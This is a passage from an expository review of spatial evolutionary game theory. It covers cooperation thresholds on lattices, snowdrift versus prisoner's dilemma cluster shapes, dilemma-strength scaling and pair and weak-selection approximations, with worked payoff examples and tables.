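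The universality class doesn't determine the threshold T_c, which depends on K and on the neighbourhood, but it explains why the threshold is hard to find by simulation. Near T_c, the typical distance between colonies, the time the lattice takes to settle and the size of the fluctuations all grow without limit. Hauert and Szabó used up to a million sites and averaged over up to a million generations, far more than in Hauert's 2002 maps.

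Hauert and Szabó studied the stamp swap, with T = 1 + r and S = −r, on a four-neighbour lattice without self-interaction. At K = 0.1 the fraction of cooperators fell to zero at r = 0.02112, again as a power law, with β = 0.57 ± 0.03. In the plane this is the point T = 1.021, S = −0.021, very close to the corner where the four quadrants meet. Hauert's growth line for best-takes-over crosses the same line of games at r = 1/3, about sixteen times as far from the corner.

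In the stamp swap, r = 0.021 means that the stamp received must be worth more than 48 times the stamp given away. Hauert and Szabó compare this threshold for unrelated players on a lattice with William Hamilton's rule for relatives, under which natural selection favors helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost, and helping a cousin if it is more than eight times the cost.

Cooperators did considerably better when Hauert and Szabó gave every player four neighbours drawn at random from the whole population than they did on the square lattice. A lattice with 3 per cent of its links rewired at random gave an intermediate result. Long-range links also changed how cooperators died out. The frequency of cooperators fell to zero linearly (β = 1), as theory predicts when local clusters no longer matter.

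### Temptation against noise

Since the threshold depends on K, one can draw a phase diagram with noise on one axis and temptation on the other. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, did this with S just below 0 and no self-interaction. They compared three structures in which everyone has four neighbours:

- the ordinary square lattice, which contains no triangles, so that no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other;
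- a square arrangement of cliques, groups of four in which everyone is linked to everyone, with one link from each member to another clique;
- the Kagome lattice, named after a Japanese basket weave, in which every player is the shared corner of two triangles.

On the square lattice, the highest T at which cooperators survive tends to 1 as the noise K goes to zero. It rises to a maximum at about K = 0.32, then falls back towards 1 as K grows. At a fixed T between 1 and this maximum, raising the noise from zero takes the lattice through two transitions, from all defectors to coexistence and back to all defectors. The curve for the cliques is nearly the same. On the Kagome lattice, the curve starts at T = 3/2 when K = 0 and falls as K increases.

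Cooperation fails on the square lattice at low noise because defectors hold many small advantages. Without self-interaction, each defector in the pair from the earlier count scores 3T and the cooperators around them score 3, so for any T above 1 the pair grows instead of shrinking. At T = 1.05 the scores are 3.15 and 3. If K is tiny, a cooperator comparing these scores almost always becomes a defector, and the reverse almost never happens. At K = 0.3, a defector from the pair who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 38 per cent. A defector facing a straight front of cooperators scores 1.05 against 3, and at K = 0.3 it still switches almost every time. Moderate noise therefore weakens the small advantages of defectors much more than the large advantages of cooperators. With a great deal of noise, even large score differences have little effect, and copying becomes nearly random.

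Cooperators on the Kagome lattice don't need the help of noise. Suppose a triangle of cooperators shares one corner with a triangle whose other two members defect. The cooperator at that corner scores 2 from its own triangle, while each defector has only that one cooperating neighbour and scores T. When T < 2, the corner cooperator is therefore safe and can convert the defectors.

Once one of the two defectors has switched, the corner scores 3, the new cooperator scores 1 and the remaining defector scores 2T. The new cooperator may well switch back, but the corner is safe as long as 2T < 3. The process can then repeat until both players have switched and the front has advanced by a whole triangle. Above T = 3/2, the remaining defector outscores the corner, and cooperators lose sites they had already gained.

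This count leaves out the larger loops of the lattice. They can't matter very much, since Szabó and colleagues found the same behaviour on a random network of triangles joined at their corners, which has hardly any short loops apart from the triangles.

A cooperator that has just advanced from a straight front on the square lattice has only one cooperating neighbour and scores 1, while the three defectors around it score T or 2T.

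Triangles alone aren't enough to sustain cooperation at low noise. The lattice of four-site cliques has a clustering coefficient of 1/2, higher than the Kagome lattice's 1/3. But a defector in a clique with three cooperators scores at least 3T, while the cooperators score at most 3, two from inside the clique and one from outside. At low noise, defection therefore spreads from one defector through the whole clique. Cooperation also can't enter a neighbouring clique, because a single cooperator among defectors scores at most 1, less than the defectors' T.

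Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperators survive as noise approaches zero when overlapping triangles form a connected network across the whole structure. Their first results on other lattices mostly agreed with this conjecture.

| Structure | Neighbours | Do overlapping triangles span it? | Cooperators as noise vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | no triangles | die out |
| Square | 4 | no triangles | die out |
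| Four-player cliques | 4 | no, the cliques are separate | die out |
| Simple cubic | 6 | no triangles | die out |
| Kagome | 4 | yes | survive up to T = 3/2 |
| Triangular | 6 | yes | survive |
| Square with diagonals | 8 | yes | survive |

They named one exception, a line of players each linked to the two nearest on either side. Triangles overlap all along it, yet the line switches sharply from all cooperators to all defectors as T grows. They also counted the body-centred cubic lattice, with eight neighbours, among the structures with overlapping triangles and reported that cooperators survive there. But that lattice has no triangles, because the eight nearest neighbours of a cube's centre are its corners, and the nearest neighbours of a corner are all centres. If the simulation result is right, cooperators can survive without noise even where there are no triangles. Roca and colleagues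 later tested the related effect of the clustering coefficient across the whole plane.

Calculation could not replace simulation for any of these results. The usual method, the pair approximation, tracks how often cooperators and defectors are neighbours but ignores larger patterns. For the square lattice at vanishing noise, it puts the threshold at T = 2, whereas simulations give T = 1. For Hauert and Szabó's stamp swap, it gives r = 0.29 instead of 0.021. It also predicts the same result for a lattice and a random network with the same number of neighbours. Szabó and colleagues reproduced the hump in the square lattice's curve only when they tracked blocks of 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 sites.

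Random payoffs can also help cooperators most when the fluctuations are of moderate size, but for a different reason. In the stamp swap, the temptation T exceeds the reward R by only r, the punishment P exceeds the sucker's payoff S by the same amount, and R exceeds P by 1. *Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions* (2007) points out that random fluctuations therefore reverse the two small gaps much more often than the large one. With r = 0.1 and independent normal fluctuations of standard deviation 0.2 on each payoff, T falls below R in about 36 per cent of cases and R below P in about one case in 5,000. With a standard deviation of 1, R falls below P in 24 per cent of cases, leaving two defectors better off than two cooperators.

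### Payoff units and dilemma strength

Rescaling a game to R = 1 and P = 0 preserves the Fermi rule's copying probabilities only if K is also divided by R − P. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 have R − P = 2, so players who use them with K = 0.4 behave like players at T = 2, S = −0.5 with K = 0.2. Some studies average a player's payoffs over its neighbours instead of summing them. With four neighbours, this divides payoff differences by four, so K = 0.1 for averages corresponds to K = 0.4 for sums.

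On the square lattice, such a change can decide the outcome. Suppose the stamp received is worth 49 and the stamp given is worth 1. The rescaled game has r = 1/48, or 0.0208, just below the threshold for cooperators to survive at K = 0.1. But because R − P is 48, K = 0.1 in the collectors' own units becomes a rescaled noise of about 0.002, where the threshold is close to zero and cooperators should die out. They survive only if K is around 4.8 in the collectors' units.

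Researchers who wanted a single measure of how hard a game makes it to cooperate also had to ask whether R − P matters. They had used two differences, T − R for the gain from exploiting a cooperator and P − S for the loss from being exploited. These differences determine the equilibrium in an infinite well-mixed population, but not when some mechanism supports cooperation.

Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2015), in *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games*, proposed to divide both by R − P:

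D_g′ = (T − R)/(R − P)  and  D_r′ = (P − S)/(R − P).

Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, call D_g′ the strength of the gamble-intending dilemma and D_r′ that of the risk-averting dilemma. With R = 1 and P = 0, these equal T − 1 and −S. Plotting them gives the T–S plane with the same four regions, but with the origin moved to T = 1, S = 0 and the S axis reversed.

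If two players meet again with probability w after each round, Ito and Tanimoto's payoffs imply that retaliating cooperators resist defectors when w > (T − R)/(T − P), which equals D_g′/(1 + D_g′). In the original stamp swap, with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, w must exceed 1/3. If the stamp received is worth 11 instead of 3, the payoffs are 11, 10, 0 and −1, and w need only exceed 1/11. The old measures, T − R and P − S, are 1 in both versions, but the division makes D_g′ 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

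Wang and colleagues proved that D_g′ and D_r′ are enough to determine stability and mixed equilibria in an infinite well-mixed population under any of five mechanisms (direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, kin selection, group selection and a simple formula for networks). They showed something similar for the chance that a single mutant takes over a finite population. On networks they relied on simulations, where the scaling worked except when players had very different numbers of neighbours. The exception probably arises partly because the scaling subtracts P from the payoff of every game. This lowers the total score of a player with 50 neighbours ten times as much as that of a player with 5, which changes the difference between their scores.

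Mobilia (2015), in *Re-parametrizing the dilemmas*, accepted that the new parameters were an improvement but asked whether they would still work under strong selection, and whether they could be extended to asymmetric games or to more strategies. The example with the 49-fold stamp is relevant to the first question. Two games with equal D_g′ and D_r′ can differ only in their unit of payoff, but under the Fermi rule that unit sets the strength of selection. So the scaling makes games with different R and P comparable, but two lattice studies are comparable only if their noise, neighbourhoods and copying rules also match. *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games* (2019) accordingly describes the results of Wang and colleagues as "fairly robust" to the choice of R and P.

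### How a few cooperators invade

A stationary frequency above zero shows that cooperators can persist, but not how they could have become established among defectors. Langer, Nowak and Hauert (2008), in *Spatial Invasion of Cooperation*, placed a few cooperators among defectors and tracked their spread. In successful invasions, the cooperators quickly reached a local balance with the defectors around them, and the mixed patch then expanded evenly. The frequency of cooperators inside the expanding patch was a good estimate of their final frequency on the full lattice.

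Cooperation also grew in two ways. Under favourable conditions the cooperators formed a single growing cluster with specks of defectors inside it, while under harsher conditions they spread as separate compact clusters.

Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, used the same approach to estimate the range of u = c/b, the cost of cooperating as a share of its benefit, in which each of the two modes occurs. Players had eight neighbours and updated one at a time by the replicator rule. They played the donation game, so T = 1/(1 − u) and S = −u/(1 − u). Starting from a 5 × 5 block of cooperators, a single connected cluster grew when u was below about 0.06, with strips of defectors running through it. Between about 0.06 and 0.15, defectors cut the cluster into pieces. Above about 0.15 (T = 1.18, S = −0.18), every invasion failed.

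In both modes, the number of cooperators grew with the square of time once the local balance was in place, as the area of a patch does when its edge advances at a steady speed. Cooperators were the majority up to u = 0.1, and their frequency then fell quickly as u approached the threshold.

At the threshold, the benefit is less than seven times the cost, compared with 48 times on Hauert and Szabó's four-neighbour lattice. The copying rules differ, but Fu and colleagues found similar results with the Fermi rule, and the overlapping triangles of the eight-neighbour lattice would be expected to produce such a gap. Under the best-takes-over rule, blocks could still grow up to u = 1/4 on the eight-neighbour lattice.

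According to EvoLudo, defectors near the threshold can't break through a straight boundary, but cooperators can advance from it. Cooperators lose ground because they don't advance together, which makes the boundary ragged and lets defectors in. For example, at T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, the first cooperator to step forward from a straight boundary has five defecting neighbours and scores 2.5, while the defector next to it scores 4.4.

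For this reason the 3 × 3 block that is enough under best-takes-over is often too small here. Fu and colleagues ran 1,000 invasions each from blocks of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 15 × 15 cooperators on 125 × 125 sites, and counted an invasion as successful if it reached the edge of the lattice. Block size mattered more as u approached 0.15. With large blocks, almost all invasions succeeded below the threshold and almost none above it. Near the threshold, cooperators needed clusters of about 60 to last, and still had on average at least three cooperating neighbours for every defecting one.

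## The snowdrift region, 1996–2010

In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators die out in a well-mixed population, so a lattice can only help them. In the snowdrift region, some cooperators survive even in a well-mixed population, so a lattice can raise or lower their frequency. Two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions about which it does, and the biologist Michael Doebeli co-wrote both.

### Fewer hawks in 1996

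Timothy Killingback and Doebeli put the hawk–dove game on a lattice in 1996. If the resource is worth s and an injury costs i, which is greater than s, two doves get s/2 each, a hawk gets s while the dove facing it gets nothing, and two hawks get (s − i)/2 each on average. Subtracting (s − i)/2 from every payoff and dividing by i/2 gives T = 1 + s/i and S = 1 − s/i. A well-mixed population therefore has a fraction s/i of hawks. (In the tutorial for his later study, Hauert writes the game as T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r with r = 2s/(s + i), but the benefit and cost he assigns to it give r = s/i.)

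Killingback and Doebeli found fewer hawks than this on the lattice, using, according to Roca and colleagues, the same best-takes-over rule as Nowak and May. Counting payoffs over eight neighbours makes the result plausible. With r = s/i, a hawk on the flat edge of a large block scores 3 + 3r and the dove opposite scores 8 − 3r, so doves advance along flat edges for r up to 5/6. Hawks spread from the corners of the block only if 5 + 5r > 8, or r > 3/5. At r = 0.4, a well-mixed population would have 40 per cent hawks, but on the lattice every hawk on the boundary of a large block scores less than its best dove neighbour, so the block shrinks from all sides.

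Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, write that the earlier work also showed that a lattice helped a strategy called Retaliator, which starts like a dove and fights only if its opponent does.

### The line S + T = 2

In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli published *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* in *Nature*. They used the shared snowdrift game, where T = 1 + r, S = 1 − r and r = c/(2b − c). Here b is the value of getting home and c is the work of clearing the drift.

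These games, like the hawk–dove games, lie on the line S + T = 2. The sum is 2 because a cooperator and a defector together earn as much as two cooperators. The drift needs clearing only once, so the two drivers gain 2b − c in total whether they share the work or one does all of it. In the stamp swap the sum is 1, because the pair gains half as much when only one collector sends a stamp as when both do.

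The line runs from T = 1, S = 1, where shovelling costs nothing, to T = 2, S = 0, where clearing the drift alone costs as much as getting home is worth. It is one diagonal of the square with T between 1 and 2 and S between 0 and 1, and the study's results do not directly cover the games on either side of it. If c lies between b and 2b, r is greater than 1 and S is negative, so the line continues into the prisoner's dilemma region. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, the commentary *Nature* printed with the study, called this harsher version the blizzard game.

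### Hauert and Doebeli's simulations

Hauert and Doebeli compared the frequency of cooperators on the lattice with the well-mixed value, 1 − r. They used lattices with three, four, six or eight neighbours per player, and both synchronous and asynchronous updating. Players copied their neighbours using a form of the replicator rule.

Hauert and Doebeli's descriptions of this rule differ in how many neighbours compete for a site. According to EvoLudo, all of them compete at once. Each neighbour that outscores the occupant succeeds with probability w, the difference in scores divided by a constant. The occupant keeps the site only if every neighbour fails. Otherwise one neighbour takes it, chosen with probability proportional to its w. In Doebeli and Hauert's review, the player compares itself with a single random neighbour, which is the replicator rule.

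The two versions favour the same strategy at different speeds. For example, at r = 0.6 with eight neighbours, a defector on a straight border scores 4.8 and faces three cooperators who score 6.2 each, so w is 1.4/12.8, or 11 per cent. The defector switches with probability 29 per cent if all the neighbours compete, and 4 per cent if it compares itself with one random neighbour.

Space helped cooperators only when shovelling was cheap. Even at moderate costs their frequency was below 1 − r, and at high costs they disappeared, although a well-mixed population would still have had some. Fu and colleagues later ran the same game with eight neighbours, the replicator rule and asynchronous updating, and their numbers show where the changes occur:

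- For r below 0.1, almost everyone cooperates, which is more than in a well-mixed population.
- For r between 0.1 and 0.78, there are fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population, often by more than 0.1. The frequency falls faster once r passes 0.68.
- Above 0.78, no cooperators survive.

For the drivers, r = 0.1 means that getting home is worth 5.5 times the work of clearing the drift, and r = 0.78 means that it is worth about 1.14 times the work. At r = 0.78, a well-mixed population would still have 22 per cent cooperators.

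Biologists already knew that when individuals live among their own kind, neighbours who help each other also compete for the same sites, which can cancel the benefit of helping. Taylor and Day considered Hauert and Doebeli's result a further limitation, caused by the shape of the clusters.

### Why the clusters branch

Much of the difference between the two games comes from how far defecting neighbours lower a cooperator's score. With eight neighbours, a defector with d cooperating neighbours scores d(1 + r) in both the stamp swap and the snowdrift game. A cooperator with j defecting neighbours scores 8 − j(1 + r) in the stamp swap but 8 − jr in the snowdrift game. At r = 0.1, each defecting neighbour lowers a cooperator's score by 1.1 points in the stamp swap and only 0.1 in the snowdrift game. Cooperators therefore need compact clusters to limit their contact with defectors in the stamp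 swap, but can tolerate that contact in the snowdrift game.

The table applies the same formulas to some typical positions in the snowdrift game.

| Cooperator | Its score | Defector beside it | Defector's score | Cooperator scores more if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a straight edge | 8 − 3r | opposite, on the edge | 3 + 3r | r < 5/6 |
| One step ahead of a straight edge | 8 − 5r | next to it, along the edge | 4 + 4r | r < 4/9 |
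| In the middle of a finger one site wide | 8 − 6r | at the side of the finger | 3 + 3r | r < 5/9 |
| At the tip of such a finger | 8 − 7r | straight ahead | 1 + r | r < 7/8 |
| In an isolated pair | 8 − 7r | touching both | 2 + 2r | r < 2/3 |
| Alone | 8 − 8r | any neighbour | 1 + r | r < 7/9 |

At r = 0.6, for example, a straight edge of cooperators is safe, and its members can convert the defectors opposite. But the first cooperator to step forward scores 5, while the defector next to it scores 6.4. That defector also outscores one of the cooperators on the edge behind it, which has 6.2, so defectors can invade an irregular edge. A finger of cooperators can still lengthen, because its tip scores 3.8 and the defector ahead of it scores 1.6. It can't grow thicker, because the defectors along its sides score 4.8 and the cooperators in it score 4.4. Those defectors eventually break the finger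 up, but the pieces survive, since even a lone cooperator scores 3.2 and its neighbours score 1.6.

This matches EvoLudo's animation of a broad stripe of cooperators close to the extinction threshold. At first the stripe's straight edges hold and grow branches into the defectors' area. Defectors then enter through the irregular edge and reduce the stripe to a skeleton. In the prisoner's dilemma the edge also becomes irregular, but the surviving cooperators form small compact groups.

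Doebeli and Hauert attribute the lower frequency of cooperators to the long, ragged border of the branches, where defectors can exploit more cooperators. The copying rule lowers the frequency further, because a defector surrounded by defectors would earn more by shovelling but has no cooperator to copy. In a well-mixed population, any defector can meet a cooperator.

Taylor and Day say that clusters change from globular to finger-like where cost equals benefit, and that the globular ones occur in the blizzard game. This can't be right on the line S + T = 2, because cooperators with eight neighbours disappear by r = 0.78, well before the blizzard game begins at r = 1. In Hauert and Doebeli's simulations, the compact clusters appeared in the stamp swap at small r, close to the corner T = 1, S = 0.

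### How a few cooperators invade

The threshold of 0.78 comes from the last row of the table. Under the replicator rule, players copy only neighbours who scored more, so a lone cooperator among defectors never switches to defection if 8(1 − r) is at least 1 + r, which gives r ≤ 7/9. When Fu and colleagues repeated their invasion runs with this game, blocks of all three sizes succeeded below the threshold and failed above it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma larger blocks had done better.

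The same condition for n neighbours is r ≤ (n − 1)/(n + 1), which gives limits of 0.50 for three neighbours, 0.60 for four and 0.71 for six. These are only estimates, because the descendants of a safe lone cooperator may still die out below the limit, and larger groups of cooperators may survive above it.

Fu and colleagues found that the spreading cooperators formed one connected cluster for r below about 0.35, with isolated specks of defectors in it. Between 0.35 and 0.7, the cluster broke up into many small branched ones. At r = 0.7, most of the clusters had only one or two members. The row for pairs suggests why. When a single cooperator converts a neighbour, the two form a pair, and above r = 2/3 the defectors that touch both members score more than either of them. Pairs then tend to shrink back to single cooperators, who are safe. This probably also explains why the frequency of cooperators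 falls faster from about r = 0.68.

To describe the shapes with a number, Fu and colleagues counted the links inside a cluster, I, and the links from the cluster to defectors, O, and defined

g = (2I − O)/(2I + O).

A 3 × 3 block has 20 links inside and 32 to the outside, so g = 0.11. Nine cooperators in a straight line have 8 links inside and 56 to the outside, so g = −0.56, and a lone cooperator has g = −1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average g stayed above 0.5 wherever cooperators survived. In the snowdrift game, it fell from nearly 1 at low r to zero at r ≈ 0.32 and was negative at higher r.

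Fu and colleagues describe a negative g as negative assortment, meaning that cooperators meet one another too rarely. But g compares a cooperator's neighbours with an even split rather than with the population's share of cooperators. In a well-mixed population with 40 per cent cooperators, g would be −0.2 even though everyone meets at random. At r = 0.32, g is zero because half of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, but a well-mixed population would have 68 per cent cooperators. If the lattice lowers this share by about 10 percentage points, as it often does, cooperators still meet each other less often than they would by chance.

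The shapes might help biologists, who often can't measure payoffs well enough to tell which game their organisms play. Paul Turner and Lin Chao found a bacterial virus in a prisoner's dilemma in 1999, and in 2003 reported that selection had turned its game into a snowdrift game. Fu and colleagues suggest that compact patches of cooperators in a microbial colony point to a prisoner's dilemma, and filaments to a snowdrift game. This rule works only when conditions are fairly harsh for cooperators. When conditions are favourable, cooperators in both games form a single large cluster, with strips of defectors in one game and specks in the other. The rule also depends on microbes spreading in roughly the way the simulated players copy each other.

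### Pair approximation

Hauert and Doebeli backed up their simulations with pair approximation, a calculation that replaces the lattice with the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. The replicator equation uses one number, the frequency of cooperators x. Pair approximation adds q, the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. Together, x and q determine the frequency of each kind of pair. In a well-mixed population, q equals x.

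For the snowdrift game, Fu and colleagues start with a random defector. Each of its eight neighbours cooperates with a probability that follows from x and q, so the number of cooperating neighbours, d, has a binomial distribution, and the defector scores d(1 + r). They then pick one of the cooperating neighbours. One of this cooperator's neighbours is the original defector, and each of the other seven cooperates with probability q, which gives the cooperator's score. The copying rule then gives the probability that the defector switches. If it does, the number of cooperators rises by one and the number of cooperating pairs by d. Adding up all the cases, and doing the same for cooperators who switch to defection, yields differential equations for x and q.

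The calculation is approximate because it assumes that the seven other neighbours cooperate independently, each with probability q. On a real lattice, some of them are also neighbours of the original defector, and their strategies depend on its surroundings. On the Moore lattice, 12 of the 28 possible pairs among a player's eight neighbours are adjacent.

This error matters most in compact clusters, where neighbouring players have many neighbours in common, and least in thin branches, so pair approximation predicts the snowdrift game better than the prisoner's dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert found that it reproduced the loss of cooperators in the snowdrift game, and Fu and colleagues found that it also predicted g well at low and moderate r. For the prisoner's dilemma it predicted g poorly, and it overestimated the extinction threshold, as it had on the four-neighbour lattice.

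Pair approximation failed at the high-r end of the snowdrift line, where it predicted that some cooperators survive at every r up to 1. One likely reason is that it allows a defector with only one cooperating neighbour to meet a cooperator who has several. The defector may then copy this high-scoring cooperator. On the lattice, however, the cooperator's cooperating neighbours would often be next to the defector too, which would raise the defector's score. A refined version that accounts for triangles predicts a threshold above which cooperators die out, but the threshold is too high, and Fu and colleagues considered the improvement marginal.

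### Drivers who work out their best reply

In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* (2005), Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues studied the same line of games with players who do not copy their neighbours. Each player sees its neighbours' strategies, but not their scores, and works out which strategy would score higher if nobody else changed. A player who would do better with the other strategy switches with probability p in the next round. Sysi-Aho and colleagues call these players myopic because the players neither remember earlier rounds nor predict later ones. They see the switches as decisions by individuals, which can happen much faster than the births and deaths of biological evolution.

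The rule is easy to state for n neighbours. If n_c of them cooperate, a cooperator earns n_c + (n − n_c)S and a defector earns n_c·T. Cooperating pays more if

n_c/n < S/(S + T − 1).

The right-hand side is the well-mixed frequency x*, which equals 1 − r on the line S + T = 2. A player therefore shovels if the share of shovellers among its neighbours is below x*. The results depend on T and S only through x*, so unlike Hauert and Doebeli's, they also hold for snowdrift games away from this line.

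In the simulations, 100 × 100 players revised their strategies one at a time in random order. The frequency of cooperators quickly settled at a constant level. The value of p affected only how long this took, and the starting mixture had little effect. With eight neighbours, about 70 per cent cooperated at r = 0.2 and about 30 per cent at r = 0.8.

Cooperators survived at every r between 0 and 1. Under this rule, a lattice of only defectors or only cooperators can't persist, because a defector surrounded by defectors starts to shovel and a cooperator surrounded by cooperators always gains by stopping.

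The frequency of cooperators changes in steps with r, since a player can only have a whole number of cooperating neighbours. If r is below 1/8, a player with eight neighbours defects only when all eight cooperate, so at equilibrium no two defectors are neighbours and every cooperator has at least one defecting neighbour. The frequency of cooperators then lies between 3/4, with one defector in each 2 × 2 block, and 8/9, with one defector at the centre of each 3 × 3 block. Sysi-Aho and colleagues derived such limits for all eight steps, and their simulated frequencies lay within them. The simulated patterns were irregular, unlike the repeating blocks, and most irregular around r = 0.5, where there are the most ways to arrange the required number of cooperators around a player. With four neighbours, a chequerboard is also an equilibrium at every r.

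They also derived cruder bounds that hold for any number of neighbours. In equilibrium, cooperators make up on average at most 1 − r of a cooperator's neighbours and at least 1 − r of a defector's. Averaging over the lattice gives a cooperator frequency between (1 − r)/(2 − r) and 1/(1 + r). At r = 0.8, this is between 0.17 and 0.56.

The comparison with imitation, again for eight neighbours, shows a reversal at both ends of the line.

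| r | Well-mixed | Lattice, imitation | Lattice, best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | above 0.90 | nearly 1 | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | below 0.80 | about 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | about 0.3 |

Imitators on a lattice cooperate more than a well-mixed population when shovelling takes little effort and less when it takes a lot. Players who choose their best reply show the opposite pattern. Sysi-Aho and colleagues concluded that the effect of space on the snowdrift game depends on how players change their strategies, and that there is no particular reason to assume imitation in models of social or economic life. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (2023) reports a similar contrast in a game with a third strategy. Where that strategy and defection formed a snowdrift game, imitation on a lattice reduced cooperation and best replies restored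 it.

### Opposite results on one line

Two extensions of the 2004 study also gave mixed results. In the first, players cooperated with some probability instead of always or never. This change makes no difference in a well-mixed population. On the lattice, according to Hauert's tutorial, asynchronous updating increased cooperation in the snowdrift game and synchronous updating reduced it, although most researchers expected more randomness to harm cooperators.

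Hauert's *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (2006) replaced pairs of players with groups of N. The first cooperator in a group adds b/N to everyone's payoff, each further one adds w times as much as the one before, and each cooperator's own payoff falls by c. If w is below 1, each additional cooperator adds less, as when several people clear the same snowdrift. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors coexist if cN/b is less than 1 but greater than w to the power N − 1. Placing the players on a lattice sometimes helped cooperators but often harmed them, and the size of the effect depended heavily on how strategies spread.

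None of this explained why, for games on the same line, Killingback and Doebeli had found more doves on a lattice while Hauert and Doebeli had found fewer. Doebeli and Hauert's review called the harmful effect robust to changes in the neighbourhood and the update rule, and Fu and colleagues got similar results with the Fermi rule. Yet Hauert's 2002 maps had shown more doves in part of this region, most clearly under best-takes-over.

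The result was also hard to reconcile with Nowak and May's. They studied the line S = 0, the lower border of the snowdrift region, and found that cooperators flourished there for temptations up to about 1.6. Raising S from 0 while keeping T fixed only increases what cooperators earn, so one wouldn't expect a lattice that protects them on the border to harm them just above it. Part of the contrast comes from the standard of comparison, which is the frequency of cooperators in a well-mixed population. That frequency is 0 on the border and rises with S, so above the border a lattice must sustain more cooperators to count as helping them. But the standard is the same for both studies of the line S + T = 2.

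The studies differed in their copying rules as well as their games. Nowak and May, and later Killingback and Doebeli, used best-takes-over and reported that space helps cooperation, while Hauert and Doebeli used a replicator-type rule. People who cited Nowak and May's result for the prisoner's dilemma beside Hauert and Doebeli's for the snowdrift game were therefore comparing results that differed in both game and rule. To separate the two effects, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez later ran both games under both rules, and they traced the disagreement to the copying rule.

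## Boundaries under weak selection, 2006–2014

The snowdrift simulations suggested that the copying rule decides whether a lattice helps cooperators, but they could test only one game at a time. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (2006), Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak showed how to calculate the outcome for every game in the plane under weak selection, the limit in which the game only slightly affects who copies whom. They placed the players on a large random network in which everyone has k neighbours, with k at least 3, and found that this population behaves like a well-mixed one playing a slightly different game.

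### Four rules and two speeds

In this model a player's fitness is 1 − w + w × (its score), and w is close to zero. If w is 0.01, rivals who score 4 and 3 have fitness 1.03 and 1.02, and the better one wins a contest between them 50.2 per cent of the time. Ohtsuki and Nowak compared four update rules:

- Under death–birth updating, a randomly chosen player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty site with chances proportional to their fitness.
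- Under imitation updating, a randomly chosen player either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, again with chances proportional to fitness. This is the probabilistic winning of Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May with m = 1, one player at a time.
- Pairwise comparison is the Fermi rule with a very large K.
- Under birth–death updating, a player chosen in proportion to its fitness reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. At weak selection this gives the same results as pairwise comparison.

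The calculation uses pair approximation, as for the snowdrift game, but weak selection makes it much simpler. Players copy each other at the normal rate, so the mixture of strategies around a typical player settles quickly. The overall frequency of cooperators, x, changes slowly because it depends on small differences in fitness. One can therefore treat x as fixed while calculating the local mixture. A cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability ((k − 2)x + 1)/(k − 1), and a defector's neighbour with probability (k − 2)x/(k − 1), where k is the number of neighbours. With four neighbours and 40 per cent cooperators, these probabilities are 60 and 27 per cent.

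On the slow time scale, x follows the replicator equation with S replaced by S + Δ and T by T − Δ. The payoffs R = 1 and P = 0 don't change. The formulas for Δ in the T–S plane are as follows.

| Rule | Δ | Where the four regions meet |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | (k + 1 + S − T) / ((k + 1)(k − 2)) | T = 1 + 1/(k − 1), S = −1/(k − 1) |
| Imitation | (k + 3 + 3S − 3T) / ((k + 3)(k − 2)) | T = 1 + 1/(k + 1), S = −1/(k + 1) |
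| Pairwise comparison | (1 + S − T) / (k − 2) | T = 1, S = 0 |

Adding Δ to S and subtracting it from T leaves S + T unchanged, so the network moves each game along a diagonal, up and to the left if Δ is positive. The game's outcome is then the one the well-mixed diagram gives at the new position. With many neighbours, Δ is close to zero and the phase diagram is nearly the same as the well-mixed one.

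### The diagram for death–birth updating

Rare cooperators spread if S + Δ is above 0, and rare defectors spread if T − Δ is above 1. For death–birth updating, these conditions become

T < (k + 1) + (k² − k − 1)S  and  T > (k² − 1 + S)/(k² − k − 1).

The two lines replace S = 0 and T = 1 as the borders of the four regions. They cross inside the prisoner's dilemma region. Both tilt slightly, so the region where the strategies coexist and the region where the outcome depends on the starting state each span less than a right angle. The shares in the table are for the prisoner's dilemma square with T between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0.

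| | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | T = 4/3, S = −1/3 | T = 8/7, S = −1/7 |
| Rare cooperators spread | T < 5 + 11S | T < 9 + 55S |
| Rare defectors spread | T > (15 + S)/11 | T > (63 + S)/55 |
| Everyone cooperates | 12% | 2% |
| Mixture | 20% | 12% |
| Outcome depends on the start | 20% | 12% |
| Everyone defects | 48% | 75% |

On the line S = 0 with four neighbours, everyone cooperates up to T = 15/11, or about 1.36, and cooperators and defectors coexist from there to T = 5. With eight neighbours, they coexist from about T = 1.15 to T = 9.

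Ohtsuki and Nowak gave two examples with k = 3. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 5, 1 and 0 has T = 1.75 and S = −0.25 after rescaling. Δ is 0.5, so the game moves to T = 1.25 and S = 0.25 and becomes a snowdrift game in which half the population cooperates. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 16, 15, 8 and 0 has T = 8/7 and S = −8/7. Δ is 3/7, and the game becomes a stag hunt in which cooperators win only if they start as more than 5/7 of the population. In a well-mixed population, defectors would win both games.

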